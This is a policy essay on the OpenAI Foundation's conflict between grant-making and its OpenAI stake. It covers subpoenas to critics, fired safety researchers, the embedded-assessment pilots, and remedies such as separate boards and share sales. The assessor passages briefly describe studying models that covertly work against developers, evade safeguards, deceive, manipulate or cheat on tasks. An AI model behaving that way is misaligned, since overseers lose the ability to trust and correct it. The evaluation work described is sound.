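Detecting such a pattern from published results would take a long time. If half of independently funded studies favoured OpenAI and the Foundation's grants produced a bias as large as the one in the Cochrane review, researchers would need roughly 200 studies of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding it. The Foundation has not yet named any grant for testing OpenAI's models. Its rejected applications would be more informative, for the same reason that unpublished trials were useful to Oostrom. If reviewers had ranked critical projects highly and the Foundation had repeatedly turned them down, a few dozen cases might be enough to reveal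 the pattern.

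## How OpenAI has dealt with its critics and outside evaluators

The Foundation does not publish the applications it rejects, so a research group thinking of applying may judge it by how OpenAI has treated people who criticise and test the company. The company was responsible for most of that treatment, but applicants have some reason to hold the Foundation partly responsible, because it appoints the company's directors and could have objected.

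### The subpoenas of 2025

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma to serve two 15-page subpoenas. One was for Johnston and the other was for The Midas Project, the watchdog group he founded and where he is the only employee. Johnston was away, so he received them by email. The Midas Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's shift toward profit. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and can be sent to people who are not parties to a lawsuit.

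That month a sheriff's deputy also served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, a nonprofit with three employees, was campaigning for SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies.

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

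OpenAI's lawyers issued the subpoenas to defend it against Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had made it "his project to take down OpenAI". OpenAI wanted to know whether he or another competitor was behind the campaigns against its restructuring.

The company and the nonprofit that became the Foundation were both defendants in the case. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes the subpoenas to the Foundation, but a company executive defended them in public. They are probably best seen as the company's work, done partly in the nonprofit's name. The nonprofit's board could have told the lawyers to ask for less, but there is no sign that it did.

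### What OpenAI demanded

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine requests in the Encode subpoena. Most of them concerned Musk. OpenAI asked about any part he had played in founding Encode, any donations from him, and any contact with him, with Meta or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid for OpenAI. But three requests covered documents that might have nothing to do with Musk:

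- the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

The Midas Project received similar demands about its funders and OpenAI's structure, though its subpoena did not mention SB 53. Johnston said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former OpenAI employee he had talked to about the restructuring. Some of the sources for *The OpenAI Files* had spoken in confidence. LASST reportedly had to look for documents on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

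### OpenAI's explanation and the replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Calvin publicly in October 2025. He said that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and that it was reasonable to ask why a safety group would side with Musk and who was paying for its work. He described the subpoena as a routine way to gather facts, not an accusation, and said that asking for "all" documents was standard opening language that the two sides' lawyers would then narrow. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards.

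Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who was funding them, according to The Decoder.

In the posts that prompted Kwon's answer, Calvin had said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. He said he could have accepted a question about Musk as having been asked in good faith, but he believed OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He also rejected a claim by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, that the company had worked to improve SB 53. According to Calvin, OpenAI had asked California's governor to waive the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which would have gutted it.

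Johnston pointed out that The Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. If Musk was funding it, he said, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it".

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, examined Kwon's legal argument. He accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. But Encode was not a party to the case. It had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers a court legal arguments, and the brief already included information about Encode's funding. The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed no such brief. All four groups had campaigned against the restructuring, Page said, and all four had also publicly criticised Musk.

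The requests about Musk seem defensible. Even Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the rest, did not fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's donations. The request for every document a small nonprofit held on a state transparency bill is much harder to justify as part of a defence against Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the link to the lawsuit was speculative and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by paying the nonprofits' legal costs.

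A group with one employee has to pay a lawyer before it can negotiate, though Kwon's point about opening language may be true of disputes between large companies. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after he received the subpoenas, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

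These costs do not establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation was plausible until Kwon defended the requests as reasonable.

### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by speaking up. He agreed that Musk was trying to harm OpenAI, but thought the company would lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

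Achiam compared the episode with an earlier one, in which OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements and the threat of taking back equity to keep former employees from criticising it. The company quickly ended the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, exposed it. Both episodes involved the company rather than the Foundation. They give a potential grantee mixed evidence, because OpenAI corrected the earlier mistake soon after it became public but defended the later one.

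### What the courts did

The magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the Musk case at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid. In August 2025, after seeing how much material OpenAI was trying to obtain, the judge said the court was reconsidering. At the end of the month, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge had, for the time being, blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta.

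That ruling weakened some of OpenAI's requests to Encode, including the one about Musk's bid, but it did not decide whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's list of funders or its documents on SB 53. Encode objected to the demand for its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. By October, Kwon was saying that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. It therefore seems that OpenAI gained little from the nonprofits and did not press the matter in court.

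### Eyes on OpenAI

The San Francisco Foundation, a community grant-maker, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Civil rights groups, labour advocates, charities and foundations formed the coalition after OpenAI explored ending nonprofit control. They wanted California to make sure assets built up for the public stayed under independent charitable control.

Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said her organisation had met OpenAI representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. She called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" to discover the coalition's strategy. Even Robert Ross, whom OpenAI had brought onto its Nonprofit Commission to advise it on philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing".

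Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition and chief executive of LatinoProsperity, asked in January 2026 whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". He found it hard to see how essentially the same board could both follow a charitable mission and maximise a business's profits.

Christiano's appointment and the medical grants have since partly answered Aguilar's question, but more directors serve both organisations now than when he asked it.

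### Critics and the Foundation's money

At least one critic has applied for and received a grant from the Foundation. PICO California, a member of Aguilar's coalition, won its $450,000 grant in December 2025, less than four months after OpenAI served the first known subpoenas.

No known grant agreement restricts criticism of OpenAI, and PICO and SecureBio have said that theirs do not. But the Foundation's standard contract is not public, and most grantees have not described their terms.

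There is also no known case of a critic refusing or returning the Foundation's money, as BRAC Bangladesh returned its grant from the tobacco-funded charity. It is not known whether any of the other six organisations that Field named, besides the San Francisco Foundation, has applied. The community funds mostly support local services and culture, so a policy group such as Encode probably had little reason to apply. A grant to Encode or The Midas Project would be much stronger evidence of tolerance than one to PICO, because those two groups have worked directly on rules or disclosures that could constrain the company.

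### The firing of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling information, and OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI also said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

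Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three researchers had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In their letter, they warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared.

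The researchers addressed their letter partly to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It is unclear whether the committee looked into the firings. The answer would matter to a laboratory with a grant to study OpenAI's models, since employees often know best where the faults are. Even a well-funded laboratory may learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to outsiders.

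### Inviting evaluators into the company

However, OpenAI has let outsiders test its models for years, and has given some of them early versions since GPT-4. A few months before the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena, OpenAI told it that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had tested its o3 model before release (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

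Such tests usually examine a nearly finished model from outside, so they may miss dangers that arise during training or when a company's own staff use the model. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a training environment. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar promise, Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. It asked for time to fix faults before assessors publish their findings, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often give software companies such time because an early report could help attackers, but the delay can also make a report less useful to customers.

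On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer |
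| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards, including failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

This is the company's programme. The Foundation did not announce it and is not known to be paying for any of it.

### Access and publication

The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has selected.

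Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which the models reason before answering. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

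Transluce controls what its report concludes. OpenAI can read the report first and ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, but OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

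Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no log to support it, readers will not learn about the gap, though they may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. That is still better than silence because it gives regulators and the press a reason to ask questions.

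Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. This limit could matter more, because such a model could do serious harm before any customer uses it. Apollo and METR will also study training, and Apollo plans to publish a report that covers internal use, so the public may still learn something about this risk.

### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go first to its contact at the company and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

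This is the Foundation's clearest role in the programme, and it is valuable. The mission-only rule should stop members from supporting a redaction to protect the share price. But all the members except Kolter and Christiano are also company directors, so Transluce would be appealing partly to people who help run the company it was complaining about.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait a set time before moving between a company and the body that assesses it. Without one, an evaluator who hoped for a job at OpenAI might write a gentler report.

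OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Goodfire's part of the programme resembles contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

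### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies devices and office space. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies but accepts free use of those companies' models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo Research or Goodfire, or what general policies the two organisations have on money from AI companies. OpenAI will provide Apollo with tools and computing power. Apollo also has a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Goodfire has a platform for analysing models, so the AI companies they study are also potential customers.

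None of the four is known to have a grant from the Foundation, but most recipients of its AI resilience money are unnamed, so one of the four could have received some. A grant to METR might raise an awkward question about METR's policy. The Foundation is not an employee of an AI company, but its money comes from OpenAI shares, as an employee's donation might.

### What researchers found lacking

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None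 of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Von Arx's criticism of the access itself is persuasive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. An employee worried about safety may also be reluctant to speak up if the company has to know about the conversation first, especially a few weeks after the three researchers lost their jobs.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but should also say clearly that it had not kept Altman's promise.

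*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks and four months are a reasonable start by that standard, but the company is free to stop when they end. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that such work might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

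Such assessments can produce unwelcome results. A METR report in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR. If the reports on OpenAI are as frank, they will be better evidence of its tolerance for criticism than the terms on which it gave the assessors access.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. SpaceX is Musk's company, so it is hard to dismiss these critics of OpenAI as his allies.

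The Foundation could probably fund such a plaintiff without breaking tax law. Charities often pay for lawsuits in the public interest, and litigation does not normally count as lobbying. California generally allows outsiders to pay for other people's cases, but the plaintiff's lawyers could not take instructions from the Foundation on how to run the case.

Company law would be a bigger obstacle. A controlling shareholder owes duties to the company and its other investors when it uses its control. Microsoft might argue that the Foundation breached those duties by paying for a lawsuit to close down OpenAI's main business. The Foundation could answer that it was making a charitable grant, not exercising control, and that investors knew about its mission when they bought shares. It is hard to predict how a Delaware court would rule.

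The nine directors who sit on both boards would almost certainly have to stand aside, because they owe loyalty to a defendant and know its legal strategy. That would leave Kolter and Christiano, but they attend the company's board meetings as observers, so they might also have to give up access to information about the case before deciding on the grant.

A judge might also doubt that the dispute was real if the Foundation, OpenAI's controlling shareholder, was funding the plaintiffs, because it appoints the directors who would decide whether OpenAI fought or settled. The four other defendants would still contest the case. They could ask the court for details of the plaintiffs' funding, as OpenAI did in 2025, and would probably publicise the answer.

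The stake gives the Foundation a strong reason to refuse grants that could lower OpenAI's value. Suppose a $5 million grant raised the chance of a court-ordered halt by one in a thousand, and a halt would cut OpenAI's value by half. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the grant would cost the Foundation about $138 million on average in lost share value, more than 27 times the grant. The numbers are invented, but the calculation would discourage any owner of OpenAI stock from making the grant.

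Whether the Foundation should pay for the suit despite the loss depends on whether a halt would serve its mission. A director who expects advanced AI to cure diseases, or who thinks a court is a poor place to set AI policy, could reject the proposal on its merits, while one who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover might see it as one of the best uses of the money.

Even that director should hesitate to fund a lawsuit, because the Foundation could restrain OpenAI more quickly by using its own powers over the company. The Foundation has no such powers over Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, so a lawsuit could restrain them in ways it cannot. But slowing those companies could make the Foundation's OpenAI shares more valuable. If it funded a case against OpenAI's competitors, they would accuse it of using charitable money to hold them back, and it would have trouble proving them wrong unless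 OpenAI had already stopped. Public Citizen, which has called the Foundation's control of OpenAI illusory, might not want the money.

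## Ways to separate the grants from the stake

Other charities and research funders have faced similar conflicts of interest, and their remedies range from publishing more about each grant to selling all their shares. The less drastic remedies would leave most of the Foundation's financial incentive in place.

### Publishing grants and refusals

A complete public list would give the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant, along with any limits on what the recipient may publish. Some of this will become public anyway, because a US public charity must name on its tax return the American organisations it gives more than $5,000 to. But the return for 2026 may not appear until late 2027, and it need not name recipients abroad. If the foundation published a list promptly, outsiders could see within weeks whether any AI resilience money was going to people who test OpenAI's models.

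Rejected proposals would reveal more about bias than funded ones, but rejected applicants may not want the publicity. The Foundation could protect them by publishing an anonymous table for each round, with each proposal's subject, the amount requested, the reviewers' score and the decision. Readers could then see if proposals to test ChatGPT scored 8 out of 10 but lost to others that scored 6. An outside auditor could check the table against the full files.

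Even these lists would miss projects that nobody formally proposed, for example because a programme officer discouraged the laboratory over the phone or a researcher expected a refusal.

Publication would require little of the Foundation beyond staff time and answering some awkward questions. So far it has named recipients for only some programmes and has published nothing comparable about the applications it refused. OpenAI's own Nonprofit Commission called for greater transparency in 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, but the commission's advice was not binding.

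### Recusal and personal shares

If the board received a proposal to audit ChatGPT, a strict recusal rule would exclude the nine directors who also serve the company, and Kolter and Christiano would decide. Delaware law lets a board delegate decisions to a committee, so the Foundation could permanently assign decisions on any grant that might affect OpenAI to a committee of those two. Staff with OpenAI shares would disclose them and either sell them or recuse themselves too.

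Such a rule would address divided loyalty and personal gain but not the Foundation's own wealth, because Kolter and Christiano would still be spending the money of a charity with about $275 billion in OpenAI stock. They would also have to work with the other nine directors afterwards.

If Zaremba owns OpenAI shares, the rule could require him to stand aside from every grant on model safety, and the Foundation would lose its programme head's advice on the subject he knows best. Selling the shares would solve this, though he might owe a lot of tax. The Foundation has announced no such rule.

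### A separate grants board

The Foundation controls OpenAI and gives money away, and different people could do these two jobs. Directors who oversee the company need to know it well, but a separate grants board could be made up of people who have never worked for OpenAI and own none of its stock.

California used a stronger version of this idea in the 1990s, when it required nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies to preserve their charitable assets for the public. These conversions created the California Endowment and two other large health foundations, each with a board separate from the company its money came from. Robert Ross, who helped lead one of the conversions, later sat on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, which asked for a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial needs.

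A separate board would take the choice of topics and recipients away from company directors. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members. If the Foundation's directors could dismiss them at will, members who wanted to stay might avoid controversial grants. Long fixed terms would help, as would giving an outsider such as California's attorney general a say in appointments.

If the new board's budget were a percentage of the Foundation's wealth each year, a fall in OpenAI's share price would still cut the board's grants. A fixed sum would avoid this.

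The Foundation could easily afford the extra salaries, but its directors would lose some control over strategy. They have not adopted the idea. The board made the final decisions even for the first community fund, and Zaremba's plan for AI resilience does not mention outside selectors.

### A gift that the Foundation cannot take back

The Foundation could go further and give, say, $1 billion to an independent charity, which would choose its own grantees. That sum is less than 0.4% of the value of the Foundation's shares. The Foundation would decide only once whether to risk funding work that hurt OpenAI. After that, no director could block funding for a particular audit or lawsuit, and applicants would have less reason to worry about offending OpenAI.

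If the OpenAI Foundation funded a separate charity to make the grants, it should pay the whole sum at the start, since Philip Morris promised its foundation 12 years of payments and then reduced them. It should pay in cash, because a charity that held OpenAI shares would have the same conflict of interest. It would also have to leave the purpose broad. A gift restricted to "technical solutions" could exclude lawsuits and campaigns for regulation as effectively as a biased director could.

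US tax law would make such a gift easier. As long as the Foundation remains a publicly supported charity, its gifts count in full as public support for the recipient. The new body could therefore also be a public charity, which would allow it to do some lobbying.

The main drawback is that the Foundation could not correct the new body's mistakes. A new charity with $1 billion and no experience might waste much of the money, or its staff might fund their friends. The Foundation is not known to have made a gift of this kind for independent oversight.

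OpenAI has tried something similar on a small scale. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said that its money would not influence how the fund chose projects, and would only fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the grant. The money probably came from the company rather than the Foundation, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the Foundation.

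OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Each project typically receives between £50,000 and £1 million.

The separation is good but incomplete. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, Kolter is one of seven expert advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus. He also chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so one person with a duty to the Foundation has some influence over the fund's research topics. There is no sign that he chose or rejected any project to benefit OpenAI.

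The fund pays for research, in fields such as game theory and cryptography, on how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI would benefit from most of the results. Its gift to the fund is therefore evidence that OpenAI will let others choose among projects it broadly favours, but not that it would let them choose to fund audits or lawsuits.

### Sharing the cost with governments and rivals

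The Alignment Project also relies on several funders, so it would survive if one of them disliked a result and left. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

The best precedent for a pooled fund is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston organization that studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980. The Clean Air Act had required carmakers to test how exhaust affected health, but the two sides distrusted each other and produced what Dan Greenbaum, HEI's president, called "dueling, defensive science".

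*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how the Health Effects Institute (HEI) limits its sponsors' influence over its research. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. One chooses studies through open competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans, but they have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. HEI publishes every result with its reviewers' comments.

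The Health Effects Institute gets roughly equal amounts of money from the EPA and from vehicle and engine makers. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a government grant of $25 million for 2015–2020. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists two dozen companies, so no single company can do much damage by leaving.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that its sponsors might not have wanted. In the 1990s, industry challenged two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. HEI paid for an independent team to reanalyse all the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. More recently, HEI funded a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. Such limits cost carmakers money, and HEI's *Annual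 Report 2025* says the result adds to the evidence for them.

An AI version could test models from every major company, with access to the same internal information. It would need a government or another funder whose interests differed from the companies'. If only OpenAI and its rivals funded it, it might be willing to criticise each of them, but all its sponsors would lose if it found that the whole industry should slow down.

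HEI's approach has limits that would matter for AI. It takes no policy positions, because its board fears people would see later results as attempts to defend earlier opinions. An AI institute with the same rule could not fund a lawsuit or a campaign for a new law. Sponsors renew their funding every five years, so they can leave if they dislike the institute's direction. The carmakers also had a legal duty to test, which gave them a reason to pay for studies regulators would trust.

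The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million programme for cities shows that it is willing to work with another funder. The Rockefeller Foundation had already supported similar projects in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. But the cities programme is about public services, and the OpenAI Foundation has not announced a pooled fund for testing AI models.

### Three foundations that owned company stock

These safeguards change who chooses grants but leave the Foundation with the same shares. Three other large foundations that began with company stock made different decisions about whether to keep it.

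The Ford Foundation sold stock in the Ford Motor Company. In 1955 it owned 88% of the company, but the Ford family held all the voting shares. According to Time's *The Ford Family Sells* (1955), the foundation had long wanted to diversify by selling at least 15% of its stock, and went ahead after the government ruled that it would owe no capital gains tax.

The Ford Foundation thought buyers would want votes, so the Ford family agreed that the foundation's shares would gain votes when it sold them to the public. The family kept 40% of the votes with about 12% of the stock, but would lose that guaranteed share in stages if it sold too much stock. The first sale, in January 1956, raised $657.9 million from 10.2 million shares. Goldman Sachs, which led the sale, says it was the largest sale of common stock up to then. The foundation finished selling in 1974.

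The Ford Foundation describes the sale as the end of a longer process of becoming independent. Before the sale, it had taken on an international mission, moved to New York and brought people from outside the Ford family onto its board, so the changes in governance did not have to wait for the sale.

The Lilly Endowment kept most of its shares. J.K. Lilly and his two sons created it in 1937 with stock in their drug company, Eli Lilly. Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls these gifts its "financial bedrock" but stresses that the endowment's board, staff and location are separate from the company's. The endowment owned 9.8% of Eli Lilly at the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy (2026), which republishes investors' filings.

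Because the Lilly Endowment kept its Eli Lilly stock, the company's weight-loss and diabetes drugs helped raise the endowment's assets to $79.9 billion by the end of 2024, more than the Gates Foundation's, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025). But in the first three months of 2026, the value of its shares fell from $99.1 billion to $84.5 billion, although it sold only 0.3% of them, according to 13Foresight. By the end of June they were worth $108.4 billion, according to SentiSense's *Lilly Endowment*.

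Lilly Endowment sells some of its Eli Lilly stock in small blocks. It reported selling about 15,600 shares for roughly $17 million on one day in November 2025 (Lilly Endowment, 2025). The endowment mostly supports religion, education and community development, so its grants seldom affect Eli Lilly's business. The OpenAI Foundation could defend its arts grants in the same way, but not its work on AI safety.

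The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is required by its articles to control the drug company Novo Nordisk. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, the foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, owns all the A shares, which carry ten votes each and which the articles forbid it to sell. Other investors can buy B shares, which carry one vote each. Novo Holdings therefore has 77.3% of the votes with 28.1% of the shares. It also manages a separate portfolio worth 238 billion Danish kroner, so the foundation does not depend entirely on the companies it controls.

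The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board and gives away large, predictable sums. The board is less independent than they say. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, used to run Novo Nordisk, according to the wiki article *Novo Nordisk Foundation*. In November 2025, after a dispute in which the company's independent directors stepped down, the foundation used its votes to make him chair of the company too.

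| Foundation | Share of the company | Control of the company | What it did with its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1955 | 88% | No votes | Sold them all by 1974 |
| Lilly, end of 2025 | 9.8% | No control | Keeps most and sells small blocks |
| Novo Nordisk | 28.1% | 77.3% of votes | Must keep control |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | About 22% (estimate) | Appoints all directors | Has announced no plan to sell |

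### Selling on a schedule

A sale would weaken the Foundation's incentive at every stage, from choosing topics to setting conditions on publication. The effect would be proportional to its size, so a small sale would do little. The table uses the earlier example of a $10 million audit that cuts OpenAI's value by 0.01%, assuming a valuation of $1.25 trillion and counting lost share value in full.

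| Share of OpenAI still owned | Loss on the shares | Benefit needed to justify the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | $27.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 11% | $13.8 million | $23.8 million |
| 5% | $6.3 million | $16.3 million |
| 1% | $1.3 million | $11.3 million |

If the Foundation sold half its shares, it would still need the audit to do more than twice as much good as it cost. It would have to sell nearly all of them to judge the audit almost as an outsider would.

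If OpenAI lists on a stock market and the Foundation sells 1% of the company every three months, selling all its shares would take five and a half years. During that time it would have a new reason to avoid bad news about OpenAI, because it would want a good price for the next shares it sells. An independent trustee could reduce this problem by selling a fixed number of shares each quarter whatever the price. The directors could not pause the sales, so they would have less reason to delay a grant that might produce bad news about OpenAI.

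The Foundation would also have to deal with its warrant, because if it sold its shares and kept the warrant, it would still gain from a very large rise in OpenAI's share price. It could transfer the warrant to another charity, if the terms allow it.

Selling the stake would leave some conflicts in place. Directors who serve both organisations would still have duties to the company, and staff might still own shares.

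### Whether the Foundation could sell and keep control

No known term requires the Foundation to own ordinary shares to keep its Class N shares, so it could sell its economic stake and keep most of its control. The Ford family and Novo both held far more votes than their share of the stock would normally give them, but neither tried to keep control without any economic stake.

The Foundation would lose some protection against other shareholders if it owned no ordinary shares. Two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would then be enough to remove a director, compared with about 85% now, though those shareholders could not appoint the replacement.

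Investors might object more strongly, because a charity with no shares could stop a profitable product without losing any money itself. OpenAI argues that the Foundation's ordinary stock aligns "long-term incentives around impact and growth", and buyers may pay more for shares in a company whose controller also wants the price to rise. The Ford family worried about selling stock that carried no real power, and its spokesman told Time, "When you have strings on it, you fool no one at all."

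However, indifference to the share price is an advantage for a charity that has to decide whether AI models are safe. OpenAI's directors must already ignore stockholders' interests when they make decisions about safety, and that would be easier if the Foundation were not a major stockholder.

### Tax and the market

The Foundation should owe no capital gains tax on the sale while it remains a public charity. But investing the proceeds could endanger that status, because interest and dividends count toward total support in the public support test. If the Foundation sold $10 billion of stock and earned 4% a year on the proceeds, it would receive $2 billion in investment income over five years. Donations like those it received from 2020 to 2024 would then make up about 0.4% of its support, below the 10% minimum.

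A badly planned sale could turn the Foundation into a private foundation, unless it qualified as a public charity in another way. It would then owe a 1.39% tax on investment gains. More importantly, the limit on business holdings might force it to give up the control of OpenAI that it was trying to keep.

The foundation could avoid this by spending the proceeds quickly or buying assets that grow in value but pay little income. It could also give the money to an independent charity, which wouldn't control OpenAI and so couldn't lose that control. A scheduled sale and an irrevocable gift therefore work better together than separately.

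Investors might take a large sale as a warning, but they would have less reason to if the schedule were announced years ahead, because the sales would happen whatever the directors knew. Ford's experience is encouraging, since Time reported a rush of orders before the shares went on sale. But Ford was making record profits, whereas OpenAI is losing money.

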